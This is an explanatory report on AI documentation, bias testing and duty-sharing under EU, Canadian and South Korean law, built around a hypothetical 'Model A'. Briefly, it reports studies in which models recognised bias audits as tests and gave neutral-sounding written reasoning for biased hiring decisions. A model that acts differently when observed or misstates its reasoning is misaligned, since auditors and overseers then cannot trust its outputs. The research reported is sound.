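The Code of Practice is a voluntary set of measures for complying with the rules on general-purpose models. Independent experts wrote it, and it came out on 10 July 2025. The European Commission's web page *The General-Purpose AI Code of Practice* (2025) lists 21 companies as signatories, including OpenAI, Google, Anthropic and Mistral AI. xAI signed only the chapter on safety and security, and Meta is not on the list. Companies that don't sign must show the Commission that they comply in some other adequate way.

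Signatories can record most of the required information in the European Commission's *Model Documentation Form*. Tick boxes beside each item show whether it is for the AI Office, national authorities or downstream companies that build systems on the model. Signatories should give downstream companies their items without being asked. The AI Office has to request its items, and national authorities have to request theirs through the AI Office.

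The form also varies the precision of the figures. For Model A, with the least precise figures allowed, some of the entries would be:

| Item | AI Office | National authorities | Downstream companies |
|---|---|---|---|
| Parameters | 2.0 × 10¹¹ | 100–500 billion | 100–500 billion |
| Training data | 1.5 × 10¹³ tokens | 2 × 10¹³ tokens | Nothing |
| Training compute | 1.8 × 10²⁵ FLOP | 10²⁵ FLOP | Nothing |
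| Training time | 50 days; 500,000 chip-days | 1–3 months | Nothing |
| Measures against bias in the training data | Description | Description | Nothing |
| Cleaning and preparation of the data | Description | Description | Description |
| Hardware and software needed to use the model | Nothing | Nothing | Description |

A downstream company cannot calculate Model A's training compute from these entries, because they give a wide range for the parameter count and omit the number of tokens. It can still check whether the model is in the stricter class by consulting the list of models with systemic risk that the Commission must publish.

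The form recommends 20 words on the architecture, 200 on measures against bias and 400 on the training process. A developer can't explain much in 200 words about how it looked for bias in 15 trillion tokens, so it needs to keep fuller records than the form. The AI Office can ask for more than the form contains.

The "intended uses" field needs particular care because it can affect a system's classification. In it, the developer describes either the uses it intends or those it restricts, consistently with its terms, instructions and advertising. If Model A's developer excludes recruitment in its terms of service but lists "support for hiring teams" in this field, the form becomes evidence against the exclusion.

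The form has no field for the model's limitations or evaluation results. Article 53 requires the developer to document its evaluation results and help downstream companies understand the limitations, so a completed form does not cover everything in the article. The Code fills part of the gap by letting downstream companies ask for more information. According to the *Transparency Chapter*, an online edition of that part of the Code by the non-profit Future of Life Institute, signatories must normally answer within 14 days if a company needs the information to understand the model or comply with the Act. But a company may not know which limitations to ask about. Model A's developer should attach a list of known limitations to the form and send it to every downstream company.

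### Further documents for models with systemic risk

The second part of Annex XI requires a developer in the stricter class to describe its evaluations in detail, including the criteria, measurements, results and method for identifying limitations. Where applicable, the developer must also describe its adversarial testing, in which people try to make the model misbehave, and any fine-tuning meant to make the model safer.

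The Code adds two main documents. The *Safety and Security Framework* covers the developer's general process for managing systemic risks, including how it decides which risks are acceptable. The *Safety and Security Model Report* covers one model, or several if the developer cannot explain them separately, and records the risk assessment and the measures the developer took. The Future of Life Institute's *Code of Practice Explorer* summarises the commitments as requiring the developer to create the report before placing the model on the market. Smaller companies may include less detail.

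Signatories also commit to publishing summaries of both documents "as necessary", a phrase that leaves room for disagreement about what the public should see. A developer could publish a page of general assurances even if its full report to the AI Office describes tests in which its safeguards failed.

### High-risk systems in the EU

A developer must complete the Annex IV documentation before a high-risk system goes on the market. It covers:

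- the system's purpose, versions, hardware and user interface
- its development, including any model from another company and how the developer changed it
- the data, design choices and cybersecurity measures
- the tests, with dated and signed reports
- its accuracy, both overall and for particular groups of people
- human oversight, risk management and monitoring after release

Small companies may use a simplified form that the Commission has to provide. The July 2026 amendment extended this option to small mid-cap companies, which are somewhat larger.

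Annex XI documentation describes a model and how the developer made it, whereas Annex IV documentation must demonstrate that a particular system meets the high-risk requirements. A developer therefore can't reuse Model A's file for its chat assistant without adding much more. If the assistant screens CVs, for example, a high score on a general reasoning benchmark does not show how accurately it assesses applicants, or whether it is less accurate for some groups.

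The instructions for use are for the deployer, such as an employer, and must state the system's intended purpose, its expected accuracy, circumstances that could create risks, including foreseeable misuse, and the measures for human oversight. Where appropriate, they also give the system's performance for particular groups and the kind of input it needs. The developer adds a copy to the EU's public database when it registers the system, except for certain systems in biometrics, law enforcement and migration. Job applicants will therefore often be able to read the instructions for software that assesses them.

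High-risk systems must also record events automatically. For a CV-screening tool, useful entries would include the time, the model version, the documents received and the ranking produced. Developers and deployers must keep the logs under their control for at least six months, unless other law, such as data protection law, provides otherwise. A longer period may be appropriate, depending on the system's purpose. If an employer keeps logs for only six months, an applicant who complains after eight may find that the record of their assessment is gone, even though the technical documentation still exists. The employer could also lose the evidence it needs to defend its decision.

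### Canada's documents for each stage

The amendments that Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada sent to Parliament in 2023 would have required a different document at each point where a model or system changed hands.

Model A's developer would have had to prepare a *model card* before supplying the model for use in a high-impact system, and give it to every company that received the model for that purpose. The government left the card's contents to later regulations. A company that wanted Model A only for a translation tool would not have been entitled to a card. The developer of a high-impact system that contained a model would also have had to make sure that a model card existed, even if the model's original developer had not written one.

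The developer of a high-impact system would also have written an operating manual for the system's operator. The operator would have published a plain-language description of how it used the system, what kinds of output the system generated and how it was reducing the risks. An operator's description gives the public more relevant information than a developer's general one can, because a hospital and a bank may use the same software very differently.

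Under the bill, the developer of a general-purpose system such as Model A's chat assistant would itself have prepared a plain-language description of the system's capabilities, limitations and risks of harm or biased output, and would have put it online if the assistant was available to the public. If a change made the description inaccurate and the assistant was still general-purpose, the bill would have treated it as a new system, and the developer would have had to meet the requirements for a first release again.

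General-purpose systems would also have needed a qualified third party to assess, before their first release, whether the developer had complied with the other requirements, including those on data, testing and human oversight. The bill required no such assessment for high-impact systems, so an assistant that mostly drafted emails would have needed one but a specialised hiring tool would not.

Developers of both kinds of system would have had to keep records of the data and processes they used in development. Developers and operators would also have needed a *written accountability framework* covering staff responsibilities, training, data and risk management. An operator's framework would have included a procedure for staff to report serious harm. The Commissioner could have demanded to see any framework and recommended corrections. The framework could have been simpler for a small business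 or a system with low risks.

### South Korea's records and explanations

In South Korea, a company that offers high-impact AI must keep records of its safety measures for five years, according to Shin & Kim's *AI Basic Act Update* (2026), a law firm's summary of the Act and its decree. These measures include risk management, user protection, human oversight and an explanation plan. Under the Act, this plan covers the AI's final results, the main criteria behind them and an overview of the training data, as far as explaining these is technically feasible.

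The company must also publish the main points of its risk and explanation plans, its measures for protecting users, and the names and contact details of the people who supervise the AI. It can put these on its website or display them at its place of business, and may leave out trade secrets.

A rejected job applicant in South Korea can therefore find the name of someone to contact, while the EU's instructions for use do not have to name a contact for the employer. But the main points published in South Korea may include little about how accurately the software assesses applicants, since Shin & Kim list no requirement to publish error rates.

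The developer of a large-scale AI system submits the results of its risk assessment to the Minister of Science and ICT and reports on its risk management system. Model A is below the Korean compute threshold, so its developer doesn't have to do this. If the chat assistant is only generative AI, the main paperwork is the advance notice to users, which can go in the terms of service or on the screen.

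### One limitation of Model A, written for three readers

Suppose Model A's developer finds that the model sometimes invents qualifications when summarising CVs, especially those in Estonian. The test results in the entries below are fictional.

| Reader | Entry |
|---|---|
| AI Office | "The test used 2,000 invented CVs in English and 2,000 in Estonian. When asked to list qualifications, Model A added at least one that was not in the CV for 20 English and 120 Estonian documents (1% and 6%). Two reviewers confirmed each error. Estonian makes up about 0.05% of the training tokens, which probably explains the difference. Further training on Estonian text had already reduced the error rate from 9%." |
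| Downstream company | "Model A adds a false qualification to about 6% of its summaries of Estonian CVs, compared with 1% for English ones. The test covered plain text only, and scanned documents may produce more errors. Test your own system on Estonian documents, and show users the passage that supports each qualification." |
| The public | "Model A may report things that are not in your document. This happens more often in languages with little text online, such as Estonian. Check important details against the original." |

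The AI Office needs enough detail to repeat the test and judge the explanation. The downstream company needs the error rate, the conditions and some advice, but not the share of Estonian in the training data. The public entry has no percentages because most users will not be summarising CVs, but it still includes the conditions under which errors are more likely. A general warning such as "Model A can make mistakes" would be accurate but of almost no use to any of these readers.

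In the EU, the first entry belongs in the evaluation results that Annex XI requires. The second helps meet the duty to explain the model's limitations to downstream companies. Article 53 does not require the third, and the Code only encourages developers to consider publishing their documentation. Canada's bill would have required a public description of the chat assistant's limitations.

A company building a CV-screening tool can use the second entry to plan its own tests, but it should not copy the 6% into its instructions for use, because it has to report the accuracy of its own system. That system might make fewer errors if it checks each qualification against the original document, or more if it handles scanned CVs.

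If Model A's developer rules out CV screening as a use, an unexplained test of CV screening in the technical documentation could look like preparation for selling a hiring tool. The developer can avoid this by describing the test as a check on foreseeable misuse.

### Trade secrets and downstream compliance

Developers have a good reason to keep some information from their customers. The mix of training data, the filters and the amount of compute together reveal much about how to build a similar model, and a customer may also be a competitor. The Act requires authorities to keep the documentation they receive confidential, but a customer's duty to do so depends mainly on its contract and on trade secrets law, and a popular model may have thousands of customers.

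A company that builds a high-risk system also has a strong case for getting more information. In its Annex IV documentation, it must describe the origin of its training data where relevant and report possible discriminatory effects. Article 10 requires the company to use suitable training data and examine it for bias. Read literally, the article covers the 15 trillion tokens used to train Model A, but the Code's form gives the company only a general account of them. *Can the EU Code of Practice improve AI transparency*, from the Open Data Institute, a British non-profit that works on data policy, argues that people need the right information to evaluate AI systems, and that much of this information concerns data practices.

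Public sources often do not fill the gap. The Foundation Model Transparency Index, a regular scorecard by academic researchers, rates AI companies on 100 indicators of what they disclose. In the 2025 edition, the average score was 40, down from 58 in 2024. IBM scored 95, while xAI and Midjourney scored 14. The 2025 edition changed some of the indicators and added companies, so the fall may exaggerate any real decline. Companies disclosed least about training data, training compute and what happens once people use their models. The Code's form also gives downstream companies little information about training data and compute.

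These scores don't show whether companies comply with Article 53, because most of the documents it requires are not public. IBM's score shows that a commercial developer can disclose far more than most do. It is weaker evidence that companies with the most advanced models could do the same, because they have more to lose if competitors learn their methods.

Trade secrets are a much better reason for withholding details of a model's training than for withholding facts about its behaviour. An error rate for Estonian CVs reveals little about how to build Model A, and a competitor with access to the model could measure it anyway. The Code's form gives downstream companies a description of the architecture but no test results. Adding known limitations and error rates would help them a great deal and do the developer little harm.

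A downstream company needs some facts about training that it cannot discover by testing. For example, if Model A's training data included the CVs the company uses for its tests, the results may overstate the model's performance. The developer could check this and answer yes or no without handing over any training data.

When a national authority checks a high-risk system that another company has built on Model A, it can also ask the AI Office for information about the model. This protects trade secrets and still lets an outsider check the facts. But it doesn't help the company that built the system before launch, when it has to show that the system complies.

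The company may get further through its contract. Article 25(4) requires a written agreement between the developer of a high-risk system and its suppliers, including the supplier of the model. The agreement must specify the information and technical access the developer needs to comply fully. The article's clause protecting trade secrets refers to two other paragraphs but not to paragraph 4, so the company could argue that secrecy does not excuse an inadequate agreement. The supplier could reply that general trade secrets law still applies. The AI Office may recommend standard contract terms. These would help small companies most, because a start-up that pays a few hundred euros a month for access to Model A can hardly negotiate its own.

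## Assessing and reducing harm and biased output

Much of the documentation for a model or system describes work its developer must do before release. The developer lists the foreseeable uses, assesses the harm they could cause, chooses measures to reduce it, tests whether the measures work, and records the risk that remains. The classification determines how much of this work the law requires and for which harms.

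| Class | Uses to consider | Harm to assess | Tests before release |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU, general-purpose model | None specified | None, but the developer describes how it looked for biases in the training data | None specified |
| EU, model with systemic risk (Article 55) | None specified | Systemic risks in the EU | Model evaluations, including adversarial tests |
| EU, high-risk system (Articles 9, 10 and 15) | Intended purpose and foreseeable misuse | Risks to health, safety and fundamental rights | Tests against metrics and thresholds set in advance |
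| Canada's bill, general-purpose system (section 7) | Any reasonably foreseeable use | Harm and biased output | Tests of the measures |
| Canada's bill, model for a high-impact system (section 9) | Use in that kind of system | Biased output | None in the section itself |
| Canada's bill, high-impact system (section 10) | Intended use and any other foreseeable use | Harm and biased output | Tests of the measures; reliable performance |

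### Foreseeable uses

Under Article 9 of the EU AI Act (Osborne Clarke's copy of the amended text), the developer of a high-risk system considers its intended purpose and reasonably foreseeable misuse. The developer can leave out risks that it could not reasonably reduce through design or technical information. Article 10 requires it to examine its training and test data for biases that could lead to discrimination, and to correct them. Article 15 requires appropriate accuracy. If a system keeps learning while in use, the developer must also guard against feedback loops, in which biased output influences later decisions.

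Canada's bill defined biased output, roughly, as output that treats people adversely and without justification on a ground of discrimination, such as race or sex. In the amendments from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, section 7 covered any reasonably foreseeable use of a general-purpose system. The ministry acknowledges in its guide to the amendments that people are "encouraged to use these systems in creative, unanticipated ways", so no list of uses could be complete. A developer could start its list with the bill's seven high-impact classes and Annex III of the EU AI Act, then add uses that customers ask for or that its own advertising suggests.

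The laws differ on uses that a developer excludes. If Model A's developer consistently rules out all high-risk uses, the chat assistant is no longer high-risk under EU law. Article 9 then no longer applies, so the developer has no duty under it to consider what happens when recruiters ignore the exclusion. Canada's section 7 would have imposed that duty, because CV screening is foreseeable even if the terms of service prohibit it.

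Section 9 would have applied when the developer supplied Model A for use in a high-impact system. It covered only biased output and left other harms to the company that built the system. This division makes some sense because bias can come from training data that only the model's developer controls. But unlike sections 7 and 10, section 9 did not itself require tests of whether the measures against bias worked.

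### The gap for ordinary discrimination

Article 55 already applies to Model A because of its training compute. Under the safety chapter of the Code of Practice, every signatory must assess four risks: loss of human control, cyberattacks, harmful manipulation, and help with chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapons. Signatories must also look for other systemic risks, including risks to fundamental rights.

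Ordinary discrimination rarely counts as a systemic risk under this scheme, because such a risk has to be specific to the most advanced models, and even a weak model can rank women's CVs slightly below identical ones from men.

Article 10 of the AI Act requires a company that builds a CV-screening program on Model A to check for bias. If the product is not high-risk, the Act does not require anyone to test for bias. A chat assistant that advises women to ask for lower salaries than men could fall into this gap. Equality law may still apply, but often only after someone has noticed the harm and complained.

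### Judging probability and severity

The AI Act defines risk as the combination of the probability of harm and its severity. *Qualifying and Quantifying Risk Under the EU AI Act* (Gasiola, Cen and Zufall, 2026) shows that each part of this definition can be read in several ways, and that developers can choose the readings that suit them.

The probability of harm depends on what the developer counts. Suppose a CV-screening tool wrongly rejects one applicant in 1,000 because of their name. The probability of harm is 0.1% per application. If an employer receives 50,000 applications a year, about 50 people lose their chance of an interview, and the tool is almost certain to harm someone. Both figures are correct, but a risk assessment that reports only the first makes harm seem much less likely.

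A developer can also get a low figure by testing very little. If it treats the observed frequency as the probability, any harm that never occurs in its tests has a probability of zero. But when a harm does not occur in *n* independent tests, its true frequency could still be as high as about 3/*n*, with 95% confidence. After 300 tests without a wrongful rejection, the true rate could be 1%, or 500 people a year at the same employer. Gasiola and colleagues call this kind of manipulation "risk hacking" and recommend estimates under more than one interpretation.

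Combining probability with severity is harder still. The simplest method multiplies the two for each possible harm and adds up the results, but this can make a catastrophic harm with a tiny probability look minor. Gasiola and colleagues think the Act implies a severity-first approach, in which the developer ranks harms by severity and then estimates the probability of the serious ones. They prefer ranking harms to valuing them in euros, because money is a poor measure of harm to free expression or democracy. For Model A, losing a job opportunity would rank far above receiving a clumsy summary, so CV screening should get more of the testing budget.

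### A bias test for CV screening

Suppose a company tests its CV-screening tool on past applicants from two groups, X and Y. The tool selects 30% of group X and 21% of group Y. The ratio of the selection rates is:

**21% ÷ 30% = 0.70**

The *four-fifths rule*, which US federal agencies set out in their 1978 guidelines on employee selection, generally treats a ratio below 0.80 as evidence of adverse impact. The tool fails this test, but the agencies meant it as a rule of thumb. Their guidelines recognized that a smaller difference can still matter and that a larger one may involve too few people to show adverse impact.

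Neither EU nor Canadian law uses the four-fifths rule as a test. The AI Act sets no fixed ratio, and Canada's definition of biased output depended on whether the adverse treatment was justified. In either place, the tool could therefore be unlawful with a ratio of 0.85 or lawful with a ratio of 0.70.

Sampling error also matters, because another set of applicants would have produced a slightly different ratio. For 1,000 applicants in each group, of whom the tool selects 300 and 210, the standard error of the ratio's natural logarithm is:

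**√(1/210 − 1/1,000 + 1/300 − 1/1,000) ≈ 0.078**

Multiplying this by 1.96 gives 0.153, which corresponds to a factor of about 1.165. Dividing and multiplying 0.70 by that factor gives a 95% confidence interval from 0.60 to 0.82.

| Applicants in each group | Selected from X and Y | Ratio | 95% confidence interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 30 and 21 | 0.70 | 0.43 to 1.14 |
| 1,000 | 300 and 210 | 0.70 | 0.60 to 0.82 |
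| 2,000 | 600 and 420 | 0.70 | 0.63 to 0.78 |

With 100 applicants per group, the result is compatible with no difference. With 1,000, the difference is clear, but the true ratio could still be just above 0.80. The whole interval is below 0.80 only in the largest of the three tests.

Real applicants may also differ in their qualifications. Researchers isolate the effect of group membership with paired tests, in which the same CV appears once with a name typical of each group. If, out of 1,000 such pairs, the tool selects both versions 200 times, only the X version 100 times and only the Y version 10 times, the selection rates are again 30% and 21%. But because each pair uses the same CV, the 95% interval for the nine-point difference narrows from 5.2–12.8 points to about 7–11 points.

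The ratio can also hide a large difference in rejection rates when a tool accepts most people. If the tool selects 95% of one group and 85% of the other, the ratio is 0.89 and passes the four-fifths rule, yet the second group's rejection rate is three times as high. A developer should report both selection and rejection rates and correct for the number of comparisons, since 20 tests at the usual 5% level will produce one false alarm on average.

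A tool with equal rates may still treat individual applicants unreliably. In *Using predictive multiplicity to measure individual performance within the AI Act*, Frohnapfel, Seyfert and colleagues (2026) point out that equally accurate models often produce different decisions for the same person. They argue that the Act requires developers to report performance for specific persons as well as for whole datasets, although Article 13 requires this in the instructions for use only "when appropriate". They propose training several comparable models and flagging people for whom the models' decisions differ.

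A company could check a recruitment tool that uses Model A by changing the order of the CVs or the wording of the instruction and counting how often each applicant's result changes. This would provide some of the information that the company would get from retraining the model several times, which is impractical for this purpose. The company could then send the unstable cases to a human recruiter.

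### Using sensitive data to find bias

A company can compare groups of real applicants only if it knows who belongs to which group. EU data protection law forbids processing "special categories" of personal data, such as ethnic origin, religion, health and sexual orientation, unless an exception applies. Sex and age are not special categories, so a company needs no such exception to compare applicants by sex or age, although ordinary data protection rules still apply.

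The AI Act's exception originally covered only developers of high-risk systems. In July 2026 the amendment moved it to a new Article 4a and extended it to deployers of high-risk systems, and to developers and deployers of other AI systems and models. Model A's developer and an employer that uses a tool built on Model A can therefore both rely on it. According to *The 47 recitals of the Digital Omnibus on AI*, an online edition of the legislators' reasons, harmful bias can also arise from a deployer's actions or in systems outside the high-risk class. One example is a scoring tool for public permits or licences.

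The exception applies only where the processing is strictly necessary to detect and correct biases that are likely to affect health or safety, harm fundamental rights or lead to unlawful discrimination. Article 4a sets six further conditions:

1. Other data, including synthetic or anonymised data, would not do the job.
2. The company limits reuse of the data and applies the best available security and privacy measures, including pseudonymisation.
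3. It controls and documents access.
4. It does not give other parties access.
5. It deletes the data once it has corrected the bias or the retention period ends, whichever comes first.
6. Its processing records explain why it needed the data.

A company will usually have to consider paired tests first, because they use invented CVs. It can justify using real data if those tests are likely to miss a bias, for example one that depends on combinations of schools, jobs and career breaks. The fourth condition prevents an employer from simply sending data on its applicants' ethnicity to Model A's developer for analysis. The fifth means a company may have to ask people for the data again when a model update brings the bias back.

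The wider exception makes bias easier to find, but it also lets more companies hold information that they could leak or misuse. An employer that records applicants' religion to check its software for bias could use the same record to discriminate. As written, the safeguards address this danger reasonably well. For everyone except developers of high-risk systems, Article 4a permits the use of this data but does not require them to look for bias, so a company that would rather not know whether its system is biased can choose not to check.

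### Evidence from hiring, credit and health

Recent experiments have produced conflicting results on how biased language models are and which groups they favour. The largest hiring test covered here, *Can LLMs Hire Fairly?* (Gao, Jiang and Yan, 2026), gave each of 14 models 24,024 pairs of invented candidates for real US job postings. The candidates in each pair differed only in whether their name was typically Black or typically White. GPT-3.5 Turbo, from 2023, chose candidates with White names 2.12 percentage points more often (95% interval 1.82 to 2.43). In an earlier field experiment with large US employers, the gap was about 1.6 points.

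None of the 13 newer models significantly favoured White names. Seven clearly favoured Black names, by 0.6 to 3.0 points, and most also favoured women. Gao and colleagues think changes in the later stages of training may explain the reversal. They don't regard it as an improvement in fairness, because a tool that favours either group treats applicants unequally.

*Gender Bias in LLM Hiring Decisions* (2026) found a similar preference for women in five models that assessed Japanese CVs, so the pattern is not limited to English or to American names. But in *Linguistic Triggers of Gender and Racial Bias in Open-Weight LLMs* (2026), six models gave women lower scores when the job advert used "agentic" language, which stresses qualities like assertiveness. Phrases that subtly signalled exclusion lowered the scores of non-White candidates by much more. The main cause in that experiment was an explicit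 label stating the candidate's group. Real CVs seldom contain such a label, so the effects may be smaller in practice.

Vohra and Ravikiran (2026), in *The Audit Decides the Verdict*, found much less bias. They sent 40,726 requests about hiring, lending and emergency medicine to five recent models, including GPT-5.6 Terra and Claude Sonnet 5. The models rated applicants, made yes-or-no decisions and ranked groups of four. None of the 36 planned comparisons showed a significant difference after correction for multiple testing. In rankings, being listed first improved a candidate's position by 0.11 places, an effect at least as large as any demographic effect in the same test.

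This result is reassuring but limited. Vohra and Ravikiran signalled race and gender only through names, and used short prompts and 12 basic profiles for each field. In hiring, they could rule out a ranking penalty of the size reported in earlier research, but they could not do so in lending or medicine. When they showed the models one CV under four names and later asked what the request was for, the models called it a test of bias or fairness 89% of the time, compared with 2% for disguised tests. The disguised tests found no significant bias either, which makes it less likely that the models avoided bias only because they recognised the test.

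Checking approval rates alone may miss bias in credit decisions. *Hidden in the Reasons* (2026) tested four open models on real US mortgage applications, varying whether the neighbourhood was mostly White or mostly minority. Across 267,936 evaluations, some of the disparities appeared in the reasons for refusal. When the prompt warned against bias, the gap in the use of the vague reason "Other" grew. Applicants have little hope of contesting that reason, whereas they can correct a specific error such as a wrong income figure.

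The evidence from health care shows larger differences. According to *AI health literacy as a foundation for responsible AI in healthcare*, Omar and colleagues gave nine models 1,000 emergency cases, each in 32 versions with the same clinical facts but different social descriptions of the patient, and collected more than 1.7 million answers. The models recommended mental health assessments for some groups of LGBTQIA+ patients about six to seven times as often as for other groups, without a clinical reason. They also recommended advanced imaging more often for high-income patients.

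*Potential to perpetuate social biases in health care* found that the bias of three Chinese models varied with the clinical task. Qwen's output suggested less pain medication for women and more transfers for uninsured patients, while Baichuan left ethnic minorities out of invented teaching cases more often than the other two models did. A hospital could therefore get a good result on one task and still learn little about a model's bias on another.

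### Mitigations that fail or shift the bias

Article 9 requires the developer first to remove or reduce risks through design as far as technically feasible, then to add controls for the risks it cannot remove, and finally to give deployers information and, where appropriate, training. Telling the model in the prompt not to discriminate is the easiest measure, but the evidence that it works is poor.

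Earlier research had found that such prompts worked in simple tests. *Robustly Improving LLM Fairness in Realistic Settings via Interpretability* (Karvonen and Marks, 2025) tested four of them in more realistic settings, adding details such as the employer's name, a description of its culture from its careers page, or an instruction to accept only the best 10% of candidates. Models that had seemed fair then showed differences of up to 12% in interview rates, always in favour of Black over White candidates and women over men. The bias did not show in the models' written reasoning, which gave neutral explanations for biased decisions. The Japanese study also found that a fairness instruction in the prompt did not remove the preference for women.

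Another option is to remove names from CVs. This blocks one source of bias, but Karvonen and Marks found that models can infer race from other details, such as membership of an alumni network at a historically Black university. Removing names also makes a paired name test useless, because the two versions of a CV become identical and the tool should treat them the same way, however it responds to the universities and clubs that remain. The company needs a second test that varies those details.

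Further training to reduce one kind of bias can worsen others. Paraschou, Clemmensen and Das (2026), in *Intra-Fairness Dynamics*, trained three small models to avoid gender bias, using questions from the BBQ benchmark. Some of these questions are ambiguous, such as whether a male or a female teacher is better at a preschool, and the correct response is to say that there is not enough information to answer. After training, the models did better overall on most kinds of bias. An average score would have hidden declines on the ambiguous questions, where all three models did significantly worse on physical appearance and there were also declines for sexual orientation and disability.

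Chand, Baca and Ferrara (2025), in *No Free Lunch in Language Model Bias Mitigation?*, found side effects with other methods too. They ran 160 experiments on ten models with four ways of reducing bias. The score for the targeted kind of bias improved significantly in only 20.6% of cases, while the scores for other kinds worsened in 31.5% of checks. The score combines stereotyping with the ability to write coherently, so some of the decline came from less coherent writing rather than more stereotyping. All ten models were small, with seven billion parameters or fewer. A model the size of Model A might do better, but its developer would have to test that.

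Karvonen and Marks had more success by changing the model's internal calculations during use. They first calculated the average difference between its internal activity on texts about different groups, such as Black and White people. This difference gives a direction in the model's internal space. For every input, they then moved the model's internal activity to the midpoint along that direction, so that the model had less information about race. In the realistic hiring tests, this usually cut the difference in interview rates to below 1%, and always to below 2.5%. Scores on a general knowledge test fell by less than 0.5% for some models and by up to 3.7% for others.

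This method requires access to the model's internals, so a company that uses Model A through a programming interface cannot apply it unless the developer offers it as an option. Until the weights are public, many of Model A's customers may be limited to prompting and removing names, the measures with the weakest supporting evidence.

### Recording the remaining risk

Article 9 requires the developer to set its metrics and thresholds before testing. Otherwise the developer could try several measures of fairness and publish whichever one the system passed. After the tests, the developer must judge the remaining risk acceptable, both for each hazard and overall, but the Act gives no figure for what is acceptable.

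Suppose the company with the CV-screening tool removes names and repeats its test on new applicants, with universities and clubs left in. A useful record would read:

> "The tool selected 560 of 2,000 applicants from group X (28%) and 520 of 2,000 from group Y (26%). The ratio of group Y's rate to group X's is 0.93, with a 95% interval from 0.84 to 1.03. The test did not cover disability, age or CVs in Estonian. Recruiters must review every rejection in those cases."

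The interval includes both 1, which would mean no difference, and 0.84, so the bias may be gone, but the company cannot claim to have removed it. The list of untested cases is as important as the ratio, because without it deployers will assume that the result applies to everyone. Canada's bill would have required records showing that the developer had taken each required step, including the tests.

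Someone also has to decide whether the remaining risk is low enough for release. The European Commission's *Risk responsibility allocation in the EU GPAI Code of Practice* (2026) explains that signatories must assign four responsibilities for models with systemic risk: oversight, ownership, support and monitoring, and assurance. The makers of a recruitment tool could sensibly divide responsibility the same way, because a sales manager with a launch deadline should not be the only judge of whether a ratio of 0.93 is good enough.

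### Assessing bias before the use is known

The argument for testing a general-purpose model for bias is that some biases come from the model itself. Gao and colleagues gave 14 models the same CVs, job postings and prompt, and still found gaps ranging from 2.1 points in favour of White names to 3.0 points in favour of Black names. One correction by the developer could also help thousands of products, while customers would otherwise each have to discover the same problem.

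The counterargument is that a model has no selection rate until someone gives it a task. Changing the job advert, the employer's description or the number of places can create a bias that an earlier test did not find. Whether a difference is unjustified also depends on the use. There may be good reason for a medical assistant to recommend different tests for men and women, but there is seldom a reason for a recruitment tool to prefer either. Vohra and Ravikiran conclude that an audit certifies only the interface and wording it tests.

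As the second argument shows, a developer cannot certify a general-purpose model as free of bias. Early testing is still useful, because if it finds a serious bias in a common task, the developer can correct it and customers can check for it. Model A's developer could test the model on a few dozen realistic tasks in hiring, lending and health care, vary the wording and context, and give customers the results and test materials. A company building a CV-screening tool would still need to test its own product.

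Canada's bill came close to requiring this. Section 7 would have made the developer of a general-purpose system consider foreseeable uses, and section 10 would have required a new assessment for each high-impact system. The EU requires the later assessment for high-risk systems but has no equivalent early duty covering ordinary bias, even for a model that thousands of companies use. Complying with such a duty would cost Model A's developer little compared with training the model on 10,000 chips for 52 days.

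## Dividing duties when the developer no longer runs the system

Testing before release cannot find every fault. Some faults appear only when people use a system for real work, and by then the developer may have lost control of it. For Model A, this could happen in four ways:

- *Handover.* Another company runs the system on its own computers.
- *Publication.* The developer publishes the weights, and anyone can run a copy.
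- *Withdrawal.* The developer stops offering the model, but some customers keep their copies.
- *Sale or closure.* The developer gets a new owner, sells its assets or goes out of business.

Suppose Model A's developer sells its chat assistant for screening CVs, an employer buys it, and nobody modifies the model. The assistant is then high-risk in the EU and would have been high-impact in Canada. When a customer uses a model through a programming interface, the developer keeps part of its control, because the customer runs the system but the developer still runs the model and can correct it or switch it off.

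### Canada's "person responsible"

Canada's original 2022 bill gave the same basic duties to everyone responsible for a high-impact AI system. A person was "responsible" if they designed the system, developed it, made it available for use or managed its operation in the course of international or interprovincial trade. Each responsible person had to establish measures against harm and biased output, monitor whether they worked, and notify the minister if the system caused or was likely to cause material harm. *Proposed Amendments to Part 3 of Bill C-27* (Austin, Akinremi and Di Felice, 2023) shows this text alongside its later replacement.

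If one company designed the assistant, a second trained it and an employer ran it, all three would have had to monitor it, even though the designer might never see it in use. The government did not want this. According to the companion document in AGORA's archive, businesses with "no practical ability to monitor the system" after development would have had different obligations from those running it. In the document's example, a university researcher publishes a model, Firm A uses it to build and sell a high-impact system, and Firm B runs that system. The researcher has no duties under the bill. Firm A is responsible for development and testing. Firm B is liable for harm the system causes only if it neglected its duties in running it.

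The bill left most of this division to future regulations, so developers had to trust rules that had not yet been written. They objected to being held responsible for what happened after deployment, which they often could not control. Companies raised a similar problem in the 2023 consultation on a voluntary code for generative AI. According to *What We Heard*, a summary by Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada, they asked where one organisation's responsibilities ended and another's began.

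The November 2023 amendments from Innovation, Science and Economic Development Canada dropped the term "person responsible". They assigned one set of duties to whoever first makes a system available and another to whoever manages its operations.

| | Before first making a system available (sections 7 and 10) | While managing its operations (sections 8.2 and 11) |
|---|---|---|
| Risks | Assess foreseeable uses; establish safeguards and test them | Identify and reduce the risks of using the system; test the safeguards |
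| Human oversight | Build in features that permit it | Make sure that people oversee the system |
| Users | Prepare a description or manual | For high-impact systems, let users give feedback and publish how the system is used |
| Serious harm | No duty to report | Investigate, stop the system and report |

Model A's developer would have done most of its work by launch day. After that, it would still have had to keep records, supply the manual and maintain its accountability framework, but it would not have had to monitor the assistant's performance or correct it unless regulations added those duties. The ministry's guide to the amendments lists incident reporting among the section 7 requirements, but the legal text requires only those who manage a system's operations to report incidents.

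An operator would have handled a suspected incident in four steps:

1. It has reasonable grounds to suspect that the system has caused serious harm, or that the safeguards against such harm do not work.
2. It investigates whether this is true.
3. If so, it stops the system until new or modified safeguards reduce the risk.
4. It reports to the AI and Data Commissioner, and notifies the Commissioner again when the system resumes.

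The ministry meant this to cover near misses too, where only luck or outside intervention prevented serious harm. Biased output alone would not have triggered the procedure, because the trigger covers only serious harm. The procedure also has no step for telling the developer. An employer could have found a dangerous fault in Model A, switched off its own copy and reported to the Commissioner while other customers kept using the model. The minister could have published a warning only if the harm was imminent and publication was essential to prevent it.

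### The operator's backstop

When duties are divided, an operator may receive a system whose developer did not fulfil its share. Section 8.2(1)(a) addresses this risk for general-purpose systems, and section 11(1)(a) does so for high-impact ones. If there are reasonable grounds to believe that the developer skipped any required step, the operator must ensure that the system meets the requirements for a first release and must keep the records that the developer should have kept.

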